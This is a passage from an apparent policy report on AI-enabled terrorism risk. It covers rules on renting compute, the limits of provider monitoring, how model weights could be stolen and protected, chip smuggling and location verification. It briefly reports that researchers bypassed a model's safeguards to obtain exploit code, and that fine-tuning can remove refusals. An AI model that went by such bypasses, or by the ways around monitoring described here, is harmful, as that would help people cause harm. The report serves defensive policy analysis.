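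One is size, since an eight-chip server that can run a strong open-weight model has about 1% of the threshold. A data centre could rent one to each of 94 companies in Libya, a D:5 country, and stay just under the threshold of 12 million TPP, even if BIS added them together. A reseller that controls only a few hundred chips can't reach the threshold by itself, whoever its customers are. The rule does cover indirect access, so a large provider has to ask whether its resellers serve Chinese companies, but the provider has little reason to ask about a customer who wants one server.

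A front company with its headquarters in Kenya or Britain and no parent in a D:5 country falls outside the control at any size. The required search for hidden owners might lead a provider to look more closely if a company's backers were in Sudan, for example, but it would not help if the backers lived where the company was registered. Terrorists have plotted attacks in many countries that the United States does not embargo.

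The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, and therefore most AI compute, because BIS controls chips as they leave the country or change use abroad. This scope makes sense for matching the limits on chip exports, but a terrorist has no reason to prefer a server abroad to one in the United States.

The rule could still help indirectly. A provider has to identify a large customer to be sure it is not Chinese, and once the provider has a system for doing this, applying it to small customers may be cheap. But the provider may also check only large customers, since checks put customers off and BIS does not require them for small ones.

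### Weapons controls that already apply

Older export controls fill part of the gap because they depend on what someone will do with an item. Under section 744.4 of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that someone will use the item to develop, make or use chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar sections cover nuclear weapons and missiles. These controls have no minimum amount of compute and no headquarters test, so they cover even a single server destined for a terrorist laboratory in Europe.

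Renting is more complicated because it may not involve transferring any item. However, Section 744.6 restricts what Americans may do in support of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and "support" includes performing a service that they know may assist. An American provider that knowingly rented chips to someone developing a biological weapon would therefore probably break the law even if the chips never moved. The section would be harder to apply to a foreign provider with no American staff.

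Sanctions apply to named people and groups. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* notes that BIS requires licences to export any item under its rules to certain people on the Treasury's sanctions list. The Treasury itself bars Americans from providing services to designated terrorists. In September 2025, BIS tried to reach front companies by extending its own restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by parties on certain government lists, including some sanctioned people (Mondaq, *BIS Closes Loophole*). It then suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and may extend the suspension (BIS, 2025). The Treasury has long had its own 50% rule, so the suspension did not make it legal to serve a company that designated terrorists own.

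BIS's May 2025 guidance covered AI training. It warned exporters that they may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they know that the provider will use them to train models for a company from an arms-embargoed (D:5) country or Macau, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It gave Americans a similar warning about helping with such training. The guidance showed that the old weapons controls could apply to rented compute, but the case it describes does not closely match that of a terrorist who only runs or slightly alters an existing model, or one who has no link to an embargoed country.

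Knowingly helping a terrorist is already illegal in most of the relevant cases, but a provider usually won't know that it is helping one. The weapons controls have the right scope for this risk but don't require anyone to collect the facts that would trigger them. Section 744.24 does require providers to collect facts, but mostly about people other than those who pose this risk.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January 2026, set conditions for selling certain chips to China. One condition is that the buyer use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer may therefore have to check its customers more carefully than American law requires of a provider in the United States.

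### What a provider can see

A provider that doesn't know who its customer is might still notice what the customer is doing, depending on the service. If the provider runs the model and the customer only sends questions, the provider can read the questions and answers or have a classifier check them, as Microsoft could. The provider sees much less if the customer rents bare chips and brings its own model.

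The provider still has billing records, which show how many chips the customer used and for how long. Multiplying those numbers by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation. The provider can often also measure power use and traffic between chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could use information like this to tell large training runs from other work without reading the customer's data. That seems right for frontier training, which keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks.

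The method fails for small jobs. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed deliver

8 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate, fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, which takes at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, would need around five minutes of computing. A student adapting a model to write poetry might produce much the same pattern of power use and traffic. Nor can anyone tell from the amount of computation whether a model is answering questions about cooking or toxins.

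Encryption limits what a provider can learn by inspecting customers' data. Customers routinely encrypt data on its way to the server, and newer AI chips, starting with the H100, can also use encryption to stop the machine's owner from reading it during the computation. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have good reasons to want this protection. It also protects model weights from dishonest technicians, so banning it would make theft easier. Contracts and privacy law also restrict inspection, even where it is technically possible.

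Someone can also divide work between providers so that no single provider sees all of it. This is a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between sites are slow. Separate questions to a model can be divided this way because they don't depend on that exchange. Providers could share customer information to catch this, but they are competitors, and they would need identity checks to know that two accounts belonged to the same person.

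Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms because so few customers are terrorists. Suppose that 100,000 people rent small servers, five of them want to make a weapon, and a monitoring system flags 80% of dangerous users and only 1% of innocent ones. It would flag four dangerous users and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly one alert in 250 would be correct. These numbers are invented, and the true share of dangerous customers is probably much smaller, which would make correct alerts even rarer.

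Records are probably more useful than alerts at this scale. If providers verify customers' names, police who already suspect someone can ask what that person rented and when, without anyone monitoring the other 99,999 customers. This doesn't help until there is a suspect, and a search under the suspect's name would miss anything rented with a stolen identity.

### Industry's objections

Companies complain most about the work of tracing owners. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) reports their reaction to the 50% ownership rule, which raised the same problem. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at a firm representing technology companies, warned that American firms could be "tied up chasing ownership records" while rivals under looser rules moved ahead. Thea Kendler, who formerly ran export administration at Commerce, said the rule's success would depend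 partly on whether small and medium-sized companies could handle the new checks.

Kendler's point matters a great deal for the terrorism risk, because a clandestine customer would probably choose a small provider, such as a reseller with five employees. Such a reseller has no compliance department, while large cloud companies already do. Governments could require only light checks on small customers, perhaps just verifying their identity and comparing it with sanctions lists, and have providers search for a customer's owners only on bigger orders. Banks do something similar. But a light check is easier to pass with someone else's documents.

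Export rules usually ignore a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule has no such allowance, so a company several steps down the supply chain may be responsible for what it knows. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about older data centre deals "contestable", because they concern the legal status of rentals that companies arranged before the rule. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since the same customers already needed a licence to obtain the chips. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't settle whether companies should have known that the old rules covered renting. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis in future.

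Cloud companies also argue that strict checks drive customers elsewhere, and India's experience partly supports this. After the 2022 order, ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their physical servers from the country instead of keeping the required records. These firms sell anonymity, so they had more to lose than an ordinary cloud provider would, but the customers who worry governments most also have more to lose from strict checks than ordinary customers do.

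Nearly every serious provider depends on American chip technology, so the US government can set conditions even for foreign companies. These conditions work well on providers that want thousands of new chips. But a small provider with a few dozen older machines may not need anything from the United States for years, and those machines are enough to run an open-weight model for a customer who gives a false name.

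## Theft of model weights from a data centre abroad

Developers don't release the weights of their best closed models, so a terrorist who wanted to use one without its safeguards would need a stolen copy. Any data centre used to train or run such a model holds all of its weights, so a new site abroad gives thieves another place to steal them from.

### Why the weights have to be on site

Chips can run a model quickly only if its weights are in their own memory. For each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer, they multiply numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, one layer after another. If a developer kept half the layers in Virginia and half in Abu Dhabi, neither site would hold the whole model, but a model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would run more than five times slower. The signal's round trip alone would add more than a tenth of a second to each token,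 which normally takes a fiftieth of a second. Training also needs the weights on site, because it changes them constantly and engineers save copies in case a machine fails.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American companies might need to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well, although a customer in Abu Dhabi can use a model that runs in Virginia.

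A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI companies from the most capable states, said that a company whose weights are stolen can no longer control who uses the model or why.

### How weights could get out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets. Outsiders can break in over the network. Employees and contractors can take a copy or help someone else take one, for money, under threat or out of conviction. An intruder in the building can reach the machines directly, and a supplier can tamper with hardware before the operator installs it. Brookings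 adds that host governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

Good protection against one way of stealing weights does not make up for poor protection against another. Armed guards around a server hall don't protect a second copy on a laptop, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. A year later the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately, not from a break-in at a data centre.

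### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. For each group, it defined a security level (SL), the protection that would probably stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Not specified |
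| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed more at each higher level. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

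RAND lists terrorist organisations among the attackers at SL3, but it did not find that they can hack as well as the best criminal syndicates. It grouped these different attackers because defending against each of them costs about the same, and its estimates of the group's abilities describe the most capable member for each type of attack.

### Could a terrorist group steal a model itself?

The public record suggests that terrorists are poor hackers. Supporters of Islamic State mostly defaced websites and took over social media accounts, including US Central Command's in January 2015. Three months later, attackers calling themselves the "CyberCaliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. This was much harder to do, but French investigators came to suspect Russian hackers.

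Terrorists have had more success using insiders. US Senate investigators reported in 1995 that members of Aum Shinrikyo had entered a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries site in Hiroshima to steal technical data, with help from a member who worked for the company. In 2000 Japanese police found that firms linked to the sect had written software for government agencies, including the Defence Agency, whose officials had not known who wrote it. A group like Aum might well manage to place a member in a data centre.

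That member would still have to gain access to the weights. Most technicians replace parts and cables and don't need to read the data on the machines. A site at SL3 should stop such an insider, because SL3 includes a programme for detecting disloyal staff and tight limits on who can handle the weights. SL2 was not designed to stop insiders, and RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks at that level. Direct theft by a terrorist group therefore seems unlikely but possible, and its likelihood depends more on how the operator runs the site than on the country it is in.

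### Receiving a model that someone else stole

A terrorist group would be more likely to receive weights that a state or a criminal gang had stolen than to steal them itself. For that to happen, the thief would have to sell, publish or lose control of its copy, and the group would have to get it while it was still better than the models they could download for free.

A state that steals a frontier model has good reasons to keep it secret. It wants the advantage for itself, and it could face severe consequences if it gave the model to terrorists and investigators traced an attack back to the state. But the model could still leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of them and, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A leaked model might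 do more lasting harm than a leaked hacking tool, because software companies can fix the flaw a tool exploits, but nobody can patch a model on someone else's machine.

Criminals steal to sell or extort, so they are more likely to let a model spread. The gang Lapsus$ published some of Microsoft's source code in 2022, and a gang whose victim refused to pay for stolen weights might publish those too. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials from a company's computers and passed them directly to Islamic State, which published them. Ferizi sympathised with the group. Most criminals would probably avoid selling to terrorists because it would attract the attention of intelligence agencies, but a gang selling anonymously might not know who the buyer was.

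This risk is much lower if a stolen model takes time to leak, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months. If a spy agency kept a stolen model to itself for a year and then lost it, terrorists would gain little that they could not already download. The main danger is a quick leak of a model well ahead of any public one. The danger would be greater still if the model had passed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, because an open equivalent might not appear for some time.

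### Running a stolen frontier model

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of the model's structure, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of the compute at under half a cent per thousand tokens for 2024 models.

That low price applies only if the chips are already there. A dozen servers would be enough to run a stolen model a few times the size of the largest open-weight one. They hold 96 H100s and would cost several million dollars to buy. At 2025 prices of roughly $2 to $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $5,000 to $7,000 a day, and the order would be an eighth of the size at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply. The user would also need engineers who could make a large model run across many machines, possibly without the developer's software.

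Most terrorist cells could not afford to run a stolen model, though Aum Shinrikyo could have. A public leak would make it easier because other people would do the engineering. Within about ten days of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. That version was tiny by today's standards, but hobbyists would certainly try to shrink a leaked frontier model too.

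### Which risks depend on the country

An American company that runs its own site abroad can bring its own security staff, rules and equipment, and most ways to steal weights don't depend on location anyway. A hacker can attack a network in Ohio as easily as one in Johor. Thiergart's example of an insider was a Google engineer in the United States who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Tampered hardware is also a danger everywhere. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that AI data centres generally depend on some components made in China.

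When an American company operates the site, the remaining risks come mostly from the host government. It can pass laws that bind the local subsidiary, send police into the building, or pressure employees who are its citizens. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. The developer is already subject to American authorities, so operating abroad adds a second government with access to the weights.

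IAPS, a think tank, expects data centres outside the West to be especially vulnerable to advanced states such as China and Russia. The host government could also take the weights. Placing a model abroad therefore raises the risk of terrorism mostly by making it more likely that a government steals the weights and then loses control of them.

Local recruitment is a possible exception, because an American company may find it harder to vet a technician in a country where it can't easily check police records or past employers. But the security services in a tightly controlled state like the UAE probably know more about local extremists than an employer in Texas knows about its applicants.

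The number of copies of the weights may matter more than their location. Every site that serves a model adds machines, staff and suppliers to protect. Anthropic's models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their security depends on other companies even inside the United States. A tenth site in Virginia would also add some risk, so only the extra risk of putting that site abroad counts towards the third premise.

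### What developers claim

Companies reveal little about how they protect model weights, and the most specific public claims seem to date from 2025. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company, or a sophisticated insider who already had access to the systems that handle weights.

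Google DeepMind set a lower target in its 2025 safety framework, which recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons. The company reasoned that attackers with few resources were unlikely to pose much of a theft threat. That is probably true of most terrorist groups, but RAND lists the well-resourced ones under SL3. The company's actual security may have been higher than the level it recommended.

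Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was a personal impression from talking to the companies. In a July 2026 report on protecting research secrets, RAND wrote that the measures at its lower levels match industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Both are weak evidence, and outsiders would need audits to know more. According to IAPS, auditors have no security standard written specifically for AI data centres.

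If these claims are accurate, developers try to stop terrorists but don't expect to stop a determined major state. The main danger would again be that a state steals the weights and someone else ends up with them.

### Safeguards for the weights

Limiting who can access the weights is the most direct protection against insiders. Most staff who work with a model need its outputs but not a copy of its weights, so a developer can give them a narrow software interface and require two people to approve any further access. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

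The size of the weights also helps defenders, because a thief has to move terabytes of data while a customer receives only text. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, and the site serves 10,000 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. All the answers together come to 2 megabytes a second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who used the entire allowance would need

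(2 × 10¹²) ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 10⁶ seconds,

or nearly 12 days, and customers would get no answers in the meantime. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used limits of this kind. RAND's experts argued about them heatedly, with some calling them extremely useful and others saying that they don't work and severely hinder legitimate use. A real site would need a much higher cap if it also produced video or moved large files for customers.

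A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so physical security matters too. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping data centres guarded or locked at all times and searching them for intruders and unauthorised devices. SL4 adds more guards and a ban on devices near the machines that hold the weights, and at SL5 nobody enters without supervision. These measures work in any country if the operator chooses and supervises the guards, but they would not keep out the host country's police or army.

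Encrypted processing on the chip, known as confidential computing, could help more at foreign sites. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the network. Before the model starts, the developer checks a signed record that identifies the chip and its software. If the record passes, the developer releases a key, and the chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the owner of the machine or building, whether a company or a government, cannot read.

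RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use. Chip makers have improved it since, but it is weakest against someone who controls the hardware and has plenty of time. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to current server processors extracted secret keys from the processors' protected areas. IAPS warns that AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or other emissions. A hostile host government might be able to exploit these weaknesses, which would not help a thief who has only network access.

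The simplest safeguard is to keep the most capable models away from the riskier sites. A developer could serve a smaller model from Abu Dhabi and answer requests for its best model from Virginia or Frankfurt, adding a fraction of a second's delay. If the smaller model were no better than the best open-weight one, stealing it would give a terrorist almost nothing. But the local model would need different weights, not just stricter filters. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights from a foreign site would also have the more dangerous Mythos.

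This would disappoint host governments that are paying for large campuses partly to have frontier AI on their own soil. It also does not work for training a frontier model, because training has to happen where the large cluster is. But it looks like the most worthwhile of these measures against theft, because it does not depend on anyone's guards, staff or chips.

### The export control on weights

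The US government has twice tried to control models directly instead of the chips that run them. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled exports, covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP used in training. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the control also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a company could not have avoided it by training in the Gulf on those chips.

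Open-weight models were exempt. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That exemption was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a closed model when a thief can download a more powerful open one. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also export controlled weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. BIS planned to require strict security from companies that stored the most advanced models in riskier places.

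The licence requirement could have reduced the theft of model weights indirectly, by limiting how many places held a copy and setting a minimum level of security for each, though it could not stop a thief directly. Of all the US controls on AI, it was probably the best suited to this risk.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In November 2026, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the rule and removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Nobody therefore found out whether the rule worked, and there now seems to be no general American export rule on where a company may keep its closed weights.

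### The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable

The second attempt lasted 18 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, limiting Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

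The reason for the directive was hacking, not CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the directive withheld an ability already available in a model that anyone could download.

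On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the directive's licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable returned the next day, while Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

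By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown would remain a concern for the company's planned stock market listing.

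The directive's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as new in two ways, because Commerce treated a model itself as a controlled item and, contrary to BIS's advice since 2009, treated use over the internet as an export. The directive also relied on a provision about foreign military intelligence, which Commerce had never used to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

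The directive was poorly targeted as a defence against terrorism, because it blocked hospitals and universities abroad but would have let an American extremist keep using Fable if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also worked only because Anthropic controlled the servers and could turn the models off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once weights are public. A developer has no more control over a copy on a thief's machines. If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June, Lutnick's letter would have cut off Anthropic's customers without stopping the thief from running the model.

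## Diverted chips, host-state misuse and attacks on data centres

An attacker might obtain AI chips directly instead of renting them or stealing a model. Smugglers could resell the chips, a host government could misuse them or lend them to an armed group, or attackers could seize the data centre. Only smuggling has a long public record, and nearly all the known buyers are Chinese companies and institutions.

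### How smugglers divert chips

Most known chip smuggling begins with an ordinary sale and a false destination. In one case, The Wire China reports, the owner of a Houston company told the server maker Lenovo that his chips were for an AI company in Thailand. After export agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, he turned to warehouses near New York, where investigators allege that workers relabelled the chips with a fake company name. The owner and his company have pleaded guilty, and officials have seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

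In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has a good count, so researchers have to work from court cases, news reports and resale adverts. Tom's Hardware describes illicit imports as only a fraction of China's total computing power.

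Penalties are a poor guide to the scale of AI chip smuggling. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor smuggling to China in the 12 months to May 2026, but about five-sixths of that came from two cases that did not involve AI chips. Applied Materials had shipped chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and employees of Cadence Design Systems had transferred chip design technology to a Chinese university. The Cadence case has the clearest link to CBRN weapons in this record, because the US government believes the university builds supercomputers that support simulations of nuclear explosions. The beneficiary would be China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

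### The Megaspeed affair

The largest alleged case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts the company's contracts at $13.3 billion, but that figure covers everything Megaspeed agreed to buy, not just what it may have diverted. When reports about the company appeared in 2025, Nvidia replied that its checks had found no sign of diversion and no shareholders in China, according to Tom's Hardware.

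The US government has since taken two formal steps and made different claims in each. On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign firms. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had happened. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open.

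In March, federal prosecutors charged two men linked to the server maker Super Micro, and a broker, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology. On 8 December they added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, to the case, alleging that he financed servers for Megaspeed and helped ship them to China. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the alleged recipients include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors also allege that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

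The broker pleaded guilty in October. One of the Super Micro men has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. The other and Shao are not in custody. No court has ruled on the allegations about Megaspeed, which describes its business as "legitimate and lawful".

Nvidia's position has shifted too. In his prepared statement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed was not responsible "to the best of my knowledge". After he answered questions in private for 11 hours on 1 December, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, and that Nvidia says it never received a formal warning.

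### Whether terrorists are among the buyers

There seems to be no public case of a terrorist group buying smuggled AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) says the committee wants chips tracked because it worries they will reach the Chinese military. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Tim Scott, who chaired a Senate hearing on 3 December, spoke of Chinese-owned companies and Chinese developers.

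The size of the orders also suggests that the buyers are companies and states. Prosecutors quote a text message in which a defendant asked Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" A terrorist group would need between one and about a dozen servers, depending on the model. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy roughly 60,000 chips, or about 7,800 eight-chip servers.

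Small groups plainly don't drive chip smuggling, but a few dozen chips bound for one would go unnoticed in it. If 140,000 chips were smuggled in a year, a single server would hold fewer than one in 17,000 of them, and no customs service could be sure of finding it. Armed groups already have procurement networks for other electronics. In July 2024, police in Spain and Germany arrested four people they suspected of buying drone parts for Hezbollah.

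A terrorist group would seldom need smugglers, though, because in most countries a company can legally buy an eight-chip server for a few hundred thousand dollars, or a used one for less. Smuggling would matter mainly to a group that was in an embargoed country or wanted a seller who kept no records. Stopping the large diversions to China would do little to keep such a group from buying chips, because the remaining grey market would still be far larger than the group needs.

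### How location verification works

Location verification is the main technical proposal against diversion. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out a version of it for IAPS in 2024. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. So the chip can be no farther away than

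300 km × (delay in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The true distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum. A cautious inspector would still use the larger figure, since signals on some radio links travel at nearly the vacuum speed.

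A smuggler in Beijing can't fake a short delay to a trusted server in Singapore, because holding back the chip's reply would only make it look farther away. Chips in their approved location can also look too far away when network traffic takes a slow or roundabout path, so the trusted servers need to be fairly close to the data centres. A more serious weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine answer from the approved country. If a chip stops answering, the inspector has to work out whether somebody has stolen it, unplugged it or put it on a closed network for good security reasons.

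Location verification is much better suited to detecting chips diverted to China than to detecting terrorist use. If an employee moved a server from a data centre in Johor to a warehouse 20 kilometres away, the delay in its reply would change by a little over a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network traffic would hide. The signal also can't identify the user, so a chip that a terrorist rented in an approved building would pass every check. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could run it offline, and the only clue would be that the chip didn't reply to location checks.

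### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Its requirements have since loosened. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 specifically required a location verification mechanism. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose from several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site.

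Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection looks sound, especially as prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used dummy servers to pass inventory audits. Dummies would fail a check that required each chip to sign a random number with its own key. Rehman also complains about the deadlines, under which the Commerce Department would have a year to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger ones might take about four years. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June kept the one-year deadline.

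In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But it confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software for customers who wanted it. A year later Radar Digital reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, which is hard to reconcile with the association's doubts about feasibility.

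The act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that legislators moved in July to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists it in the negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) expected a House vote within days and quoted a former White House official who said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Such a requirement might do more about anonymous customers than tracking would, depending on which customers the department covered.

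### A host government's own weapons

A host government can use the compute in its country more easily than any outsider can, because it has police and courts and often owns part of the operator. Compute would do little to help it build a first nuclear bomb, since American scientists designed theirs with mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Compute would probably help more with chemical and biological weapons, if the government already had good scientists and laboratories.

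Some host states have given outsiders more reason to worry than others. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The UAE, by contrast, promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Malaysia have all joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, although the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

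A giant American-run campus would be a poor place for a secret weapons programme. Foreign engineers might notice the work and report it, and the government could then lose its supply of chips. The government would also have little need for the campus, because fewer than a thousand chips are enough to train a large biological design model. It could keep that many in a military building, out of sight of foreign staff. The danger therefore comes from a government with a modest number of uninspected chips, and refusing to approve a 5-gigawatt campus would not remove that danger.

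### Helping an armed group

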